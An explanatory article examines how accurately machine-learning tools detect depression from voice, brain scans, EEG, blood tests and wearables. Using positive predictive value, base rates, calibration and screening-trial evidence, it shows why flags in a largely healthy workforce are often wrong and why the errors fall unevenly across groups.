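This model is newer than the one in the 2025 study, so that study's sensitivity and specificity do not apply to it. Its developers trained and tested it on about 863 hours of speech from roughly 35,000 people, or about a minute and a half each. Their description, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists no accuracy figures, but they released the model's scores with the participants' questionnaire results and demographic details. Outside researchers can therefore calculate how often the model is wrong and for which groups, which companies in this field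 rarely allow.

The developers state that the model uses only the sound of speech, not its meaning. But they built it on Whisper, OpenAI's system for turning speech into text. Because Whisper was trained to recognize words, the model may have access to what people said as well as how they said it. If someone answers "How was your day?" with "I couldn't get out of bed", the words alone would help predict the PHQ-9 score. Testing the model on people who all read the same sentence would show how much it depends on sound.

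The developers intend the model for recordings of a single person speaking English, although Chang's slides had called the product "language-agnostic". They warn that it may do worse with background noise and advise against using it for diagnosis without a clinician. Their list of intended uses includes continuous monitoring of depression and anxiety, but the description contains no evidence that the model can track changes in one person over time.

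The software doesn't enforce these limits. The FDA reviews a device when a company wants to market it for a medical purpose, so an employer with recorded calls can download the model and run it without asking the agency. If the recordings contain both a customer and an employee, the score could reflect either voice or a mixture. The released code also helps users choose their own thresholds. A clinic might set them to miss fewer patients, but an insurer could set them to flag as many applicants as it likes. Because the company has closed, it can't withdraw the model or warn users if a serious fault appears.

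Chang told Hart that misuse is less of a worry in practice than in theory, because the organisations with the greatest incentive to abuse the technology face the highest barriers to deploying it. This is plausible for a large insurer that answers to regulators and lawyers, but less convincing for a small employer, who needs only some recordings and someone able to follow the installation instructions. Such use would also be hard to detect. Chang had promoted the product to the FDA's advisers as "invisible to the patient", and an employee whose calls are already recorded would notice no difference.

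Hart also quotes Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, who says that open releases often lack the records of training and safety testing that regulators expect. A company seeking approval for a device based on the model would probably have to add its own data and repeat much of the validation. Someone willing to skip approval would not have to do this work, so the release helps unreviewed uses more than reviewed ones.

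Other companies are introducing speech models into routine services. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) evaluated a model designed to use both the words and the sound of speech. The researchers came from Highmark Health, an American insurer and care provider, and Ellipsis Health, a speech-analysis company. They note that most earlier studies were small and took place in highly controlled settings.

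### Brain scans and four million models

Brain scans record the organ in which researchers expect to find depression. The largest systematic test of whether scans can identify the illness is *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, which Winter and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2024. They scanned 856 people with current or past depression and 945 healthy people in two German cities, then trained and tested about four million models on different kinds of scan, including scans of brain structure and activity.

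Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, depending on the type of data and model. Labelling every participant healthy would have been 52.5% accurate. Combining several kinds of scan didn't help, and neither did analysing people separately by age, sex or treatment. The study tested so many models that a shortage of algorithms is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. The groups' brains may differ on average, but individuals within each group differ much more.

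Part of the problem may lie in the diagnosis. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* describes a circular problem in which researchers hope to replace diagnosis by symptoms with biological markers, but judge each marker by how well it reproduces that diagnosis. If "depression" covers several illnesses with different causes, no single brain pattern will match the label, and a marker that measures a real biological difference could still fail the test.

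Depressive episodes in bipolar disorder can look like ordinary depression. Treating them with antidepressants alone can destabilise a person's mood, according to *Multimodal classification of mood disorders using structural MRI and polygenic risk scores*, a UK Biobank study from July 2026 that combines brain scans with genetic data. The researchers say that objective tools for telling the two conditions apart, or either from good health, are still limited in clinical practice.

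### The four subtypes

If depression is several illnesses, researchers could look for subtypes within the diagnosis. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues used data from more than 1,100 patients and healthy people and reported four subtypes, each with its own pattern of connections between brain regions and its own mix of symptoms. Patients with different subtypes also seemed to respond differently to magnetic brain stimulation, which raised the possibility that a scan could one day help doctors choose a treatment.

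*Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains how Drysdale and colleagues derived the groups from 220 of the patients. Each patient had scores for individual symptoms and a set of connectivity values, which measure how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of the connectivity values and a weighted sum of the symptom scores that correlated as strongly as possible. They kept the two most strongly correlated pairs of sums, which placed each patient at a point on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm then divided the patients on this map into four groups.

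In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga and colleagues repeated this procedure on other patients with depression and anxiety, added stricter statistical tests, and found no stable or statistically significant subtypes. They traced the problem to both main steps. Canonical correlation analysis can produce extremely high correlations even when brain and symptoms are unrelated, and the clustering algorithm returns groups for any data.

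The first fault comes from having many measurements and few people. Suppose 200 patients each have 150 connectivity values that are pure noise. If a researcher weights the values to best fit a symptom score in these patients, the weighted sum will explain, on average, 150/199, or 75%, of the variation in that score, a correlation of about 0.87. The same weights would predict nothing in new patients. Drysdale and colleagues had also chosen their connections by how well they correlated with symptoms in the same patients, which pushes the correlation up further.

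A fair test has to include that selection. The researcher shuffles the symptom scores so that each person's brain data is paired with someone else's scores, then repeats every step. If the shuffled data give correlations just as high, the original result is no evidence of a link.

The second fault is that a clustering algorithm can divide data into groups even when there are no distinct groups to find. For example, an algorithm set to find four clusters will split a map of evenly scattered houses into four neighbourhoods. To show that the groups are real, researchers have to find that the points are more clearly separated than they would be in a single continuous cloud, and that similar groups appear when they leave some patients out.

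The failed replication doesn't prove that depression has no biological subtypes. Its patients came from a different clinical population, and Dinga and colleagues write that the original evidence is too weak to settle the question. They add that patients may differ by degree along biological scales rather than form separate groups.

Later studies disagree on the number of subtypes. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) reported six among 801 patients. The researchers started with a theory about which brain circuits might malfunction, then measured how far each patient's circuits differed from those of healthy people. The six groups differed in symptoms, performance on behavioural tests and response to several treatments. In March 2026, *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision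 mental health* reported three subtypes in each of two datasets, and noted that another team had found only two. Finding three in both datasets strengthens that result, but the number still seems to depend on the method.

Subtypes might help a doctor choose a treatment, but even a successful set wouldn't show whether a new person is depressed, because the researchers formed the groups from people who already had a diagnosis.

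### Faces and later depression

A 2026 study in *Science Advances* tried to forecast depression from how the brain processes angry faces. The theory, as Petrova (2026) describes it in *Machine learning uncovers early warning signs of depression in brain scans*, is that the brain recognises an expression by combining what the eyes see with expectations stored in memory. Someone who relies too heavily on those expectations might see a threat in a face that shows little sign of one.

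Han Lu, Qiang Luo and their colleagues built a neural network that simulates how people learn to recognise emotions, and analysed brain scans from 1,332 nineteen-year-olds. They report that stronger reliance on expectations in the visual cortex, which processes sight, was linked to a higher risk of depression up to four years later.

When a study compares patients with healthy volunteers, the illness or its treatment may have caused any difference it finds. Measuring people before they become ill avoids this problem. But it is much easier to find a link with later risk than to forecast which individuals will become depressed. Most people stay well, so even a large study includes few new cases. If 8% became depressed, 1,332 people would yield about 107 cases. A model with many adjustable parts can fit the peculiarities of so few people, as the subtype research showed, so a forecast needs external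 validation. It would also require a scanner and a face-viewing task for every person assessed, which rules out passive use.

### EEG and blood

EEG is cheaper and more portable than MRI, and some employers have already put EEG headgear on workers. The evidence that it can detect depression is modest. A 2019 meta-analysis by Widge and colleagues in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* examined a related task, predicting which depressed patients would respond to treatment, and found a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.68. They concluded that EEG was not reliable enough for clinical use, because researchers had under-reported negative results and seldom tested their models on new patients. A headset worn at work would pick up more interference than those recordings, which came largely from research and clinical settings where people can sit still.

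Blood tests have also found average differences, especially in inflammation. In a 2019 meta-analysis in *Psychological Medicine*, Osimo and colleagues estimated that 27% of people with depression had raised C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation. A test based on that marker alone would miss nearly three-quarters of people with depression and flag many people with an infection or another inflammatory illness.

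Researchers now combine several substances for this reason. Jentsch, Burger and colleagues had found promising markers in earlier work. In *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder with a panel of serum and urine biomarkers* (2026), they applied machine learning to those markers in a larger and more varied group. If such a panel also worked in new patients, a clinic could use it alongside an interview. Because it requires both blood and urine samples, an employer couldn't use it without employees noticing.

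## What does a flag mean when most people monitored are well?

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a model classifies people whose condition researchers already know. Anyone who receives or acts on a flag needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that a flagged person is depressed. PPV depends on the base rate, the share of the monitored group who are depressed. In the Depresjon dataset, 42% of participants were patients. The share is far smaller in a workforce, so even an accurate model has many more chances to flag a well person than a depressed one.

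### Counting the flags

Suppose an employer monitors 10,000 workers, of whom 8% are depressed. That makes 800 depressed workers and 9,200 others, whom this section calls well. A model with the pooled sensitivity (0.89) and specificity (0.93) that Liu and colleagues report for detection would flag 712 depressed workers and 644 well ones. Of the 1,356 people flagged, 712 are depressed, so the PPV is 53%.

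Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate p:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all workers who are depressed and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, whether or not they are depressed.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged person is depressed equal the odds before the test multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity/(1 − specificity). This ratio is how many times more likely a depressed person is to be flagged than a well person. Here it is 0.89/0.07, or 12.7. The odds before the test are 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, so the odds after a flag are about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%, as before.

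| Test (sensitivity, specificity) | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, pooled by Liu and colleagues (0.89, 0.93) | 712 | 644 | 88 | 53% |
| Episodes, pooled by Liu and colleagues (0.86, 0.65) | 688 | 3,220 | 112 | 18% |
| The same episode test, if 2% will have a new episode | 172 | 3,430 | 28 | 5% |
| Kintsugi's voice software (0.713, 0.735) | 570 | 2,438 | 230 | 19% |
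| Wrist movement, tested on people left out of training (0.65, 0.78) | 520 | 2,024 | 280 | 20% |

The 2% row applies to forecasting. Fewer employees will become depressed in the coming months than are already depressed, so if an employer tried to predict new cases, about 20 of every 21 flags would be wrong.

Mazur and colleagues reported a PPV of 69.3% for the voice software, far above the 19% in the table. The difference comes almost entirely from the base rate, because just over 45% of their participants had a high PHQ-9 score. They point this out and give 8.6% as the national prevalence of major depressive episodes. The table also applies the study's accuracy to everyone, although the software gave no result for a fifth of participants.

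An employer learns almost nothing from a flag if the model doesn't work on new groups of people. The best earlier algorithm in the GLOBEM study had a balanced accuracy of 52% on new groups of students. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 52%, a flag would raise the chance that a worker is depressed from 8% to 8.6%.

The absence of a flag looks much more reliable than a flag, mostly because 92% of the workers were well to begin with. Only 1% of the workers the detection model doesn't flag are depressed, compared with about 3% of those the voice software doesn't flag.

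### How many workers are depressed?

Estimates of the base rate depend on how depression is defined. SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance use, reports in its *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) that 7.4% of American adults had a major depressive episode in the past year, including 9.1% of those aged 26 to 49. Since most episodes last two to six months, fewer are in an episode in any given week.

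The PHQ-9 gives a higher figure. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over scored 10 or more between August 2021 and August 2023. The figure is probably higher partly because the PHQ-9 classifies more people as depressed than clinical interviews do.

People with jobs are less often depressed than people without. Li and Chu (2024), in *The protective role of employment in depression*, used national survey data from 2005 to 2018 and found depression in 8.6% of adults overall, 11.8% of those without work and 6.6% of part-time workers. *US Workers' Self-Reported Mental Health Outcomes by Industry and Occupation* reports frequent mental distress, a broader measure, in 9.6% of workers. Assuming a rate of 8% therefore seems reasonable for an ordinary workforce, though it could be too high for a strict diagnosis and too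 low for a questionnaire score.

The base rate also differs between workforces. Brody and Hughes found PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more in 22.1% of people below the poverty line and in 7.4% of those with family incomes at least four times that level. If the detection model were equally accurate in both groups, 78% of flags would be correct in the poorer group and 50% in the richer one.

### The 76% in the meta-analysis

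Liu and colleagues used a Fagan nomogram to work out what their pooled result would mean for a patient. On this three-scale chart, a straight line drawn from the probability before a test through the likelihood ratio ends at the probability after the test. They started from a probability of 20% before the test and reported "a positive likelihood ratio of 76% and a negative likelihood ratio of 3%".

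The published figures must be the chances that a flagged person and an unflagged person are depressed, rather than likelihood ratios, which are multipliers. The positive likelihood ratio is 12.7, and the negative one, (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, is 0.12. At a base rate of 20%, these give probabilities of 76% and 3%, which match the published figures. At a base rate of 8%, the probabilities fall to 53% and 1%. A base rate of 20% would suit American teenagers better than a typical workforce, since 19.2% of the teenagers in Brody and Hughes' data scored 10 or more.

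Even 53% is a best case. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled specificity runs from 0.87 to 0.96, which gives a PPV between 37% and 66%. Specificity matters so much because well workers far outnumber depressed ones. Losing one percentage point of specificity adds 92 false flags, whereas losing one point of sensitivity removes only eight correct ones.

Specificity is also the figure the underlying studies are most likely to have overstated, because many of their participants without depression were healthy hospital employees. None of the pooled results comes from a test in a new place or year, where accuracy usually falls.

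### A test that runs every week

A watch can test its wearer repeatedly, which gives it more chances to raise a false flag. Suppose a weekly test has a specificity of 95% and its errors are independent from week to week. A well worker would then have about a 7% chance (0.95^52) of getting through a year without a flag, and about 93% of well workers would receive at least one. To keep that share down to 5%, the weekly test would need a specificity of 99.9%.

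Errors in repeated checks of the same person are not independent. A nurse on permanent nights sleeps at unusual times every week, and someone with a slow, flat voice has it on every call. Sex is another stable trait associated with false flags. In supplementary data from the voice study by Mazur and colleagues, women made up 77.6% of the people with false flags, compared with 69.4% of the whole test group. The software wrongly flags well women about twice as often as well men.

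The table shows three ways the 23,920 false flags the employer receives each year could be distributed among the 9,200 well workers. Weekly specificity averages 95% in each case.

| How the errors fall | Well workers flagged at least once in a year | False flags per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 5% chance each week | 8,561 (93%) | 2.6 on average |
| 920 workers have a 32% chance each week and the rest have 2% | 6,304 (69%) | 16.6 for the 920 and 1.0 for the rest |
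| The same 460 workers every week | 460 (5%) | 52 |

When a model's errors are correlated, it wrongly flags a few people repeatedly and most people never. These errors are also harder to recognise. A manager who sees the same person flagged in 17 weeks of the year will probably take this as strong evidence of depression, but the model may have made the same mistake 17 times.

For the same reason, repeating a test may not confirm its result. Suppose the employer acts only on workers whom the detection model flags twice in a row. The PPV would rise from 53% to 93% if the two tests' errors were independent, but it would stay at 53% if the second test always gave the same result as the first. To be useful, a second check has to draw on different information.

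### What a score of 0.52 means

Ines, the invented accountant, scored 0.52 in her bad week. This score can be read as a 52% chance of depression only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 52% of people who score about 0.52 are depressed.

AUC measures how well scores rank people, not how well they are calibrated. If a developer halves every score in a calibrated set, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the scores no longer match the real frequencies.

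A change in base rate is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose half the people in the training data were depressed, giving starting odds of 1 to 1, and the model was well calibrated for them. Ines's score of 0.52 corresponds to odds of 0.52/0.48, or 1.08. In a workforce with a base rate of 8%, the starting odds are 0.087 instead of 1, so her odds become 1.08 × 0.087, or 0.094. Her chance of being depressed is about 9%, barely above the 8% for a colleague picked at random. A score of 0.92 would correspond to an even chance. This correction assumes that only the proportion of depressed people has changed, and that depressed and well workers produce the same kinds of data as their counterparts in the training data.

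Researchers can check calibration by comparing scores with outcomes in the new group, but they often don't. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review of models for a related problem, found that only 5% of development studies and 28% of external validations had correctly evaluated both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell cases from non-cases.

A model used in a new setting may need adjustment even if it still ranks people well. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, tested a model built on Swedish population registers on people who had come to a large English hospital after self-harm, measuring both its ranking and its calibration. A workplace system would need an equivalent test, which would require the employer to find out which workers are depressed.

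### Where to set the threshold

The operator also has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a flag. If missing a depressed person does M units of harm and flagging a well person does F units, a calibrated model should flag anyone whose estimated probability of depression exceeds F/(F + M). For example, if a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold is 10%.

The next table applies this to the 10,000 workers. It assumes bell-shaped scores with averages 1.2 standard deviations apart, which is the difference in activity between patients and controls in Depresjon. The last two columns show the total harm if each false flag counts as 1 unit and each missed case counts as 1 unit in one column and 10 in the other.

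| Specificity chosen | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | PPV | Harm if a miss counts as 1 | Harm if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 708 | 4,600 | 92 | 13% | 4,692 | 5,520 |
| 0.73 | 581 | 2,523 | 219 | 19% | 2,742 | 4,713 |
| 0.95 | 263 | 460 | 537 | 36% | 997 | 5,830 |
| 0.99 | 104 | 92 | 696 | 53% | 788 | 7,052 |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 800 | – | 800 | 8,000 |

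If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the strictest setting does only slightly better than not using the model. If a miss is ten times worse, the second row is best, although four in five of its flags are wrong. A low PPV may therefore reflect a deliberate and defensible choice. A setting strict enough to produce a high PPV can miss most of the people who need help.

Mazur and colleagues set their thresholds to keep both false positives and false negatives low in a sample where nearly half the people had high scores. The same thresholds won't generally minimise errors in a group where 8% have high scores. How much weight each kind of error gets depends on whose harm the operator counts. A clinic may be held responsible for missing a patient, but an employer that rejects a well applicant loses little and may never learn of the mistake.

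### When the outcome is rare

Suicide is the outcome many people most want such systems to prevent, and it is much rarer than depression. Researchers have tried to predict it for decades, mainly from health records, so there is much more evidence about these predictions than about those from wearables.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups over time, the models had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. Most of those studies followed patients, and the yearly suicide rate in them was 0.7%. At that rate, the PPV was 6%. Older risk scales do about as well. Carter, Milner and colleagues found a pooled PPV of 5.5% for them in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*.

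The suicide rate in the general population is much lower. Spittal and colleagues put it at 0.01% a year, or about 100 deaths among a million people. A model with the same accuracy would flag 45 of those 100 people, miss 55, and wrongly flag 49,995 others. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

The review also found that accuracy varied with study design. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, studies that compared selected cases with selected controls had a pooled AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%. Studies that followed whole groups had an AUC of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 46%. The wearable studies that compared patients with healthy staff were designed much like the case-control studies. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

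With shorter forecasts, a larger share of flags are false alarms, which matters for devices meant to give timely warnings. Among people leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, about twice what the models achieved, the PPV would be 58% for the year and 30% for the four weeks. Self-harm within 24 hours is rarer still, so at the same likelihood ratio the PPV would be even lower.

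A model can have a high AUC even when few of the people it flags go on to have the predicted outcome. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports an AUC of 0.86 for suicide deaths among patients of mental health specialists. The 5% of visits with the highest scores preceded 48% of the deaths, so the model did find a group at higher risk. Yet only 0.26% of the patients in that group, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days. According to SMI Adviser, an American information service for clinicians, the review *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) found a PPV below 1% for most models. SMI Adviser concludes that the models are not useful in isolation.

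### When a low PPV is acceptable

Whether one correct flag in 385 is too few depends on what the flag leads to. It is far too few to justify admitting someone to hospital, but it may be enough to justify a phone call. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* calculated the PPV at which acting on a flag would be cost-effective for a health service. Active contact and follow-up required a PPV of 0.07% for suicide death or 0.8% for a suicide attempt. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required 0.2% for death or 1.7% for an attempt. The outpatient model exceeded all four thresholds, with a PPV of 0.26% for deaths and 5.4% for attempts. The comparison is rough because the model's patients came from specialist care, while the thresholds were calculated for primary care.

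Spittal and colleagues disagree with using models in this way. More than half the people who later harm themselves or die fall below the usual threshold, so a service that helps only flagged patients misses most of those it hopes to reach. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm. They also found that the models met one of 12 established criteria for a screening programme and partly met another. The two positions are compatible if a flag only adds an inexpensive offer of contact and nobody loses care because they weren't flagged.

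For depression, a questionnaire is the obvious cheap follow-up. When the watch flags someone, a private message asks them to complete the PHQ-9, and a clinician contacts only those who score 10 or more. Suppose the questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, as Negeri and colleagues found, and its errors are independent of the sensor model's.

| First stage | Questionnaires sent | Depressed and referred | Well and referred | Missed | PPV |
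|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone gets the questionnaire | 10,000 | 680 | 1,380 | 120 | 33% |
| Detection model (0.89, 0.93) | 1,356 | 605 | 97 | 195 | 86% |
| Episode model (0.86, 0.65) | 3,908 | 585 | 483 | 215 | 55% |
| Voice software (0.713, 0.735) | 3,008 | 485 | 366 | 315 | 57% |

The second stage removes 85% of the false flags, and the final PPV is above 50% even with the weaker sensor models. Two-stage screening also leads to far fewer referrals of well people than giving everyone the questionnaire. But it misses more depressed people, because anyone the sensor model doesn't flag never gets the questionnaire. A PHQ-9 takes a few minutes, so a clinic that can give it to everyone has to decide whether fewer unnecessary referrals justify the additional missed cases and the constant monitoring.

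Asking people directly seems to add information that other data lack. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report*, models based on health records had an AUC of 0.71 for attempts within a month and 0.65 within six months, while models based on patients' own answers had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77.

The calculation assumes that the watch and the questionnaire make independent errors, which is doubtful when developers have trained the sensor model to reproduce PHQ-9 scores. For example, the watch could flag the parent of a newborn for broken sleep, and the parent could then truthfully report the same broken sleep on the questionnaire. If the questionnaire wrongly confirmed 40% of the false flags instead of 15%, the PPV would fall from 86% to 70% for the detection model and from 55% to 31% for the episode model.

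The second stage also depends on honest answers. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* gives as a reason for seeking objective signals that people may misreport their condition to protect their salary or career. If half the depressed workers flagged by the detection model hid their symptoms, the two stages together would find 303 of the 800 instead of 605. An employer might then trust the watch over the worker's answer, but that would discard the second stage and bring the PPV back to 53%.

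Finally, the first flag must not harm the worker. If only the worker sees it, a false flag takes a few minutes to resolve and may cause some worry. If a manager also sees it, all 644 well workers flagged by the detection model are exposed as possibly depressed before any of them has answered a question, and a later negative result may not change the manager's impression.

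## Does flagging help people, and who bears the mistakes?

A correct flag helps a depressed person only if it leads to effective care that the person would not otherwise have had.

### The case for monitoring

Many people with depression go untreated. Clinicians identify only about half of patients with major depression, and 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of becoming ill, according to *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care. Across 385 studies, psychotherapy reduced symptoms by an average of 0.72 standard deviations, though the effect in primary care patients was smaller, at 0.42.

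According to *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression*, a focus group study, many patients don't seek help until their symptoms are severe or have lasted a long time, and then they join a waiting list. Recovery is less likely when treatment does not start within the first few months. Others may never discuss their depression with a doctor. Of Americans who die by suicide, 83% saw a primary care clinician in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before they died.

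A watch can collect data without an appointment, and it keeps recording when someone feels too low to fill in a form. If the data led to a conversation in the third week of a depressive episode instead of the fourth month, that could spare the person a long illness.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who start treatment late may differ from those who start early in ways that slow their recovery. Patients whose depression doctors miss also tend to be less ill. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* cites a World Health Organization study in 15 cities, in which patients with unrecognised depression had milder symptoms and did no worse than others. It adds that later studies suggest a significant minority who might benefit from treatment still go undetected.

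### Trials of acting on the data

No published trial of adequate size seems to have tested whether passive monitoring for depression, followed by an offer of care, leaves people better off. A few smaller trials have tested parts of this approach.

*Personalized digital intervention for depression based on social rhythm principles* (Frank, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 133 psychiatric outpatients in Utah. Everyone's phone recorded movement, location and screen use for 16 weeks. Half the patients also received lessons on keeping regular routines and, every two or three days, a short message based on their own data. Someone who slept in at weekends, for example, might get a suggestion to meet a friend for coffee at eight on Saturday.

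Symptoms fell at about the same rate in both groups. By week 16, the group that received messages had improved by 1.5 points more on the PHQ-8, but it had also started a point higher, so the final averages were probably only about half a point apart. Among the 28 patients who started with scores of 15 or more, those who received messages improved faster, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they had also started higher, at 18.6 compared with 16.3.

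The researchers, some of whom were affiliated with the digital health company HealthRhythms, had planned to use other questionnaires but switched to the PHQ-8 because scores on those barely changed. Even a clear success would have shown only that the messages help people already in treatment, because the trial had no unmonitored group and was not looking for undiagnosed illness.

A German trial in bipolar disorder comes closer to testing a flag. Its protocol, *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system*, describes 18 months of phone monitoring for every patient. When phone activity crosses a set threshold, the psychiatrist contacts the patient in one group but never sees the warning in the other. A registry copy, Tundra Space's *Smartphone-based Ambulatory Assessment of Early Warning Signs*, lists 148 patients and a completion date of May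 2023, but the researchers do not seem to have published the results. For depression itself, Veeva's *Personalized Depression Treatment Supported by Mobile Sensor Analytics* describes a 22-participant trial in which clinicians do or do not receive weekly reports based on sensor data.

The largest relevant trial used a questionnaire instead of sensors. Researchers identified 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts suggested a raised risk, and offered some of them help. According to the USPSTF, care management made no difference to the rate of suicide attempts. A brief online course in coping skills was linked to a rate 29% higher than under usual care. So an automated offer of help can do harm even when the flag is reasonable.

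Benefits are also hard to detect because people drop out at every step between the flag and recovery. In the earlier example of 10,000 workers, 800 are depressed, and the detection model and questionnaire together find 605. If doctors already know about half of those, half of the rest accept treatment, and one in five of those treated recovers because of it, there would be about 30 extra recoveries. That would lower the share of depressed workers from 8.0% to 7.7%. A trial would need about 126,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

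A trial could be much smaller if it randomised only workers confirmed to be depressed and untreated. If 40% would recover without an offer of care and 50% with one, the trial would need about 385 workers in each group, or 770 in all. That is still several times as many as any of the sensor trials above enrolled.

### Why national bodies disagree about screening

With so little direct evidence on sensors, the best guide is the much larger literature on screening with questionnaires. Expert bodies have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

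The USPSTF recommends screening all adults. It reviewed 17 trials with 18,437 participants, and in the eight that reported comparable figures, the odds of being depressed after about six months were 40% lower in the screened groups. If 20% of people would otherwise have been depressed, that would reduce the share to about 13%. Average symptom severity did not clearly improve. Most of the programmes also added extra care, and only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened control group. In the others, everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only one group's clinicians saw the results. Across the trials, 93% of participants were women.

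In October 2025, Canada's equivalent body, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, made a strong recommendation against routine questionnaires. Its *Depression in Adults (update)* counts only trials that separated the effect of screening from that of extra care. It found three, in American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth. Their results were either very uncertain or showed little to no difference in symptoms.

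The Canadian panel estimates that giving the PHQ-9 to 100 people would correctly flag nine, wrongly flag 13 and miss two. It rates the overall evidence as very low in certainty, but argues that screening has no demonstrated benefit and would certainly place important demands on a stretched health system. Screening could also draw resources away from people already known to need help. The panel still wants clinicians to ask patients how they are and to watch for symptoms.

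Britain also advises against screening. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026) reports that 10% to 32% of people in the general population who screen positive on common questionnaires have depression. It found only three relevant studies published since 2019. One was the same trial of 1,500 heart patients that the Canadians used. Over 18 months, unscreened patients averaged 339 days free of depression, compared with 351 for those whose doctors received the screening result and 343 for those who were also offered treatment. The differences were not statistically significant.

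The largest of the three studies compared nearly five million Taiwanese adults whose health check included depression screening with an equal number who had no such check. The screened group was 63% more likely to start treatment for depression and 7% less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital. Suicide rates did not differ overall, but they were higher among screened people aged 65 and over. The study was not randomised, and people who attend health checks may differ from those who don't, even after statistical adjustment. In *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026), the committee invited comments until August on a proposal to stop reviewing the subject unless significant new evidence appears.

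The American and Canadian panels disagree mainly about which trials should count. The American panel judges screening together with the care that follows, whereas the Canadian panel looks at what screening adds by itself. An employer that flags people without arranging treatment is offering something closer to what the Canadian panel found ineffective. Arranging treatment does not guarantee a benefit either, because the heart patients in the third group were offered care and did no better.

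None of these bodies bases its advice on sensors. The USPSTF also found no evidence on how often to screen and suggests starting with adults who have never been screened, so a watch that produces a score every week goes far beyond the USPSTF's advice.

### Who gets the wrong score

Some groups get more of the errors than others, which averages don't show. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, trained a model on two-week summaries of location, phone use and sleep from 650 Americans and tested it on people left out of the training. Its overall AUC for identifying a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more was 0.55, and it did worse in several groups.

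| Group | People | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 650 | 0.55 |
| Men | 168 | 0.52 |
| Black or African American | 61 | 0.50 |
| Unemployed | 90 | 0.46 |
| Family income below $20,000 | 98 | 0.46 |
| No health insurance | 43 | 0.45 |

Some of these groups are small. The study's confidence intervals measure only how much the results changed when the researchers split the same people differently, so results for new participants could vary more.

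Adler and colleagues also compared people across groups, which matters when an operator applies one threshold to everybody. When they paired a well unemployed person with a depressed person who was not unemployed, the model gave the well person the lower score only 38% of the time. Depressed people with jobs scored higher than well people in the other employment groups only 43% of the time. The model therefore tended to score unemployed people too high and employed people too low. It also gave higher scores to older people and those on low incomes, whether or not they were depressed, and lower scores to men. The voice software that missed 41% of depressed men had a similar fault.

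The same behaviour can be linked to less depression in one group and more in another. Among employed people, a one-standard-deviation increase in how regular their daily movements were was associated with about 15% lower odds of depression, but among people receiving disability benefits it was associated with about 55% higher odds. Adler and colleagues suggest that for people on low incomes or disability benefits, regular travel may mean stressful appointments with government offices. It could also have meant a job with a high risk of infection, since they collected the data during the pandemic. A model without data on which group a person belongs to has to apply the same rule to both.

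### Shift work, pregnancy, illness and medicines

Some of the errors come from jobs and medical conditions that change the body in ways a watch can't tell apart from depression.

| Circumstance | How it can imitate depression | How it can hide depression |
|---|---|---|
| Night shifts | Daytime sleep and irregular bedtimes | Physical work keeps step counts high |
| Pregnancy | Faster resting heart rate, broken sleep, fewer steps | People put real symptoms down to the pregnancy |
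| Arthritis, heart failure or chronic pain | Fewer steps and more time in bed | Activity is already low, so a further drop is small |
| Wheelchair use | Very low step counts | Steps do not change when mood does |
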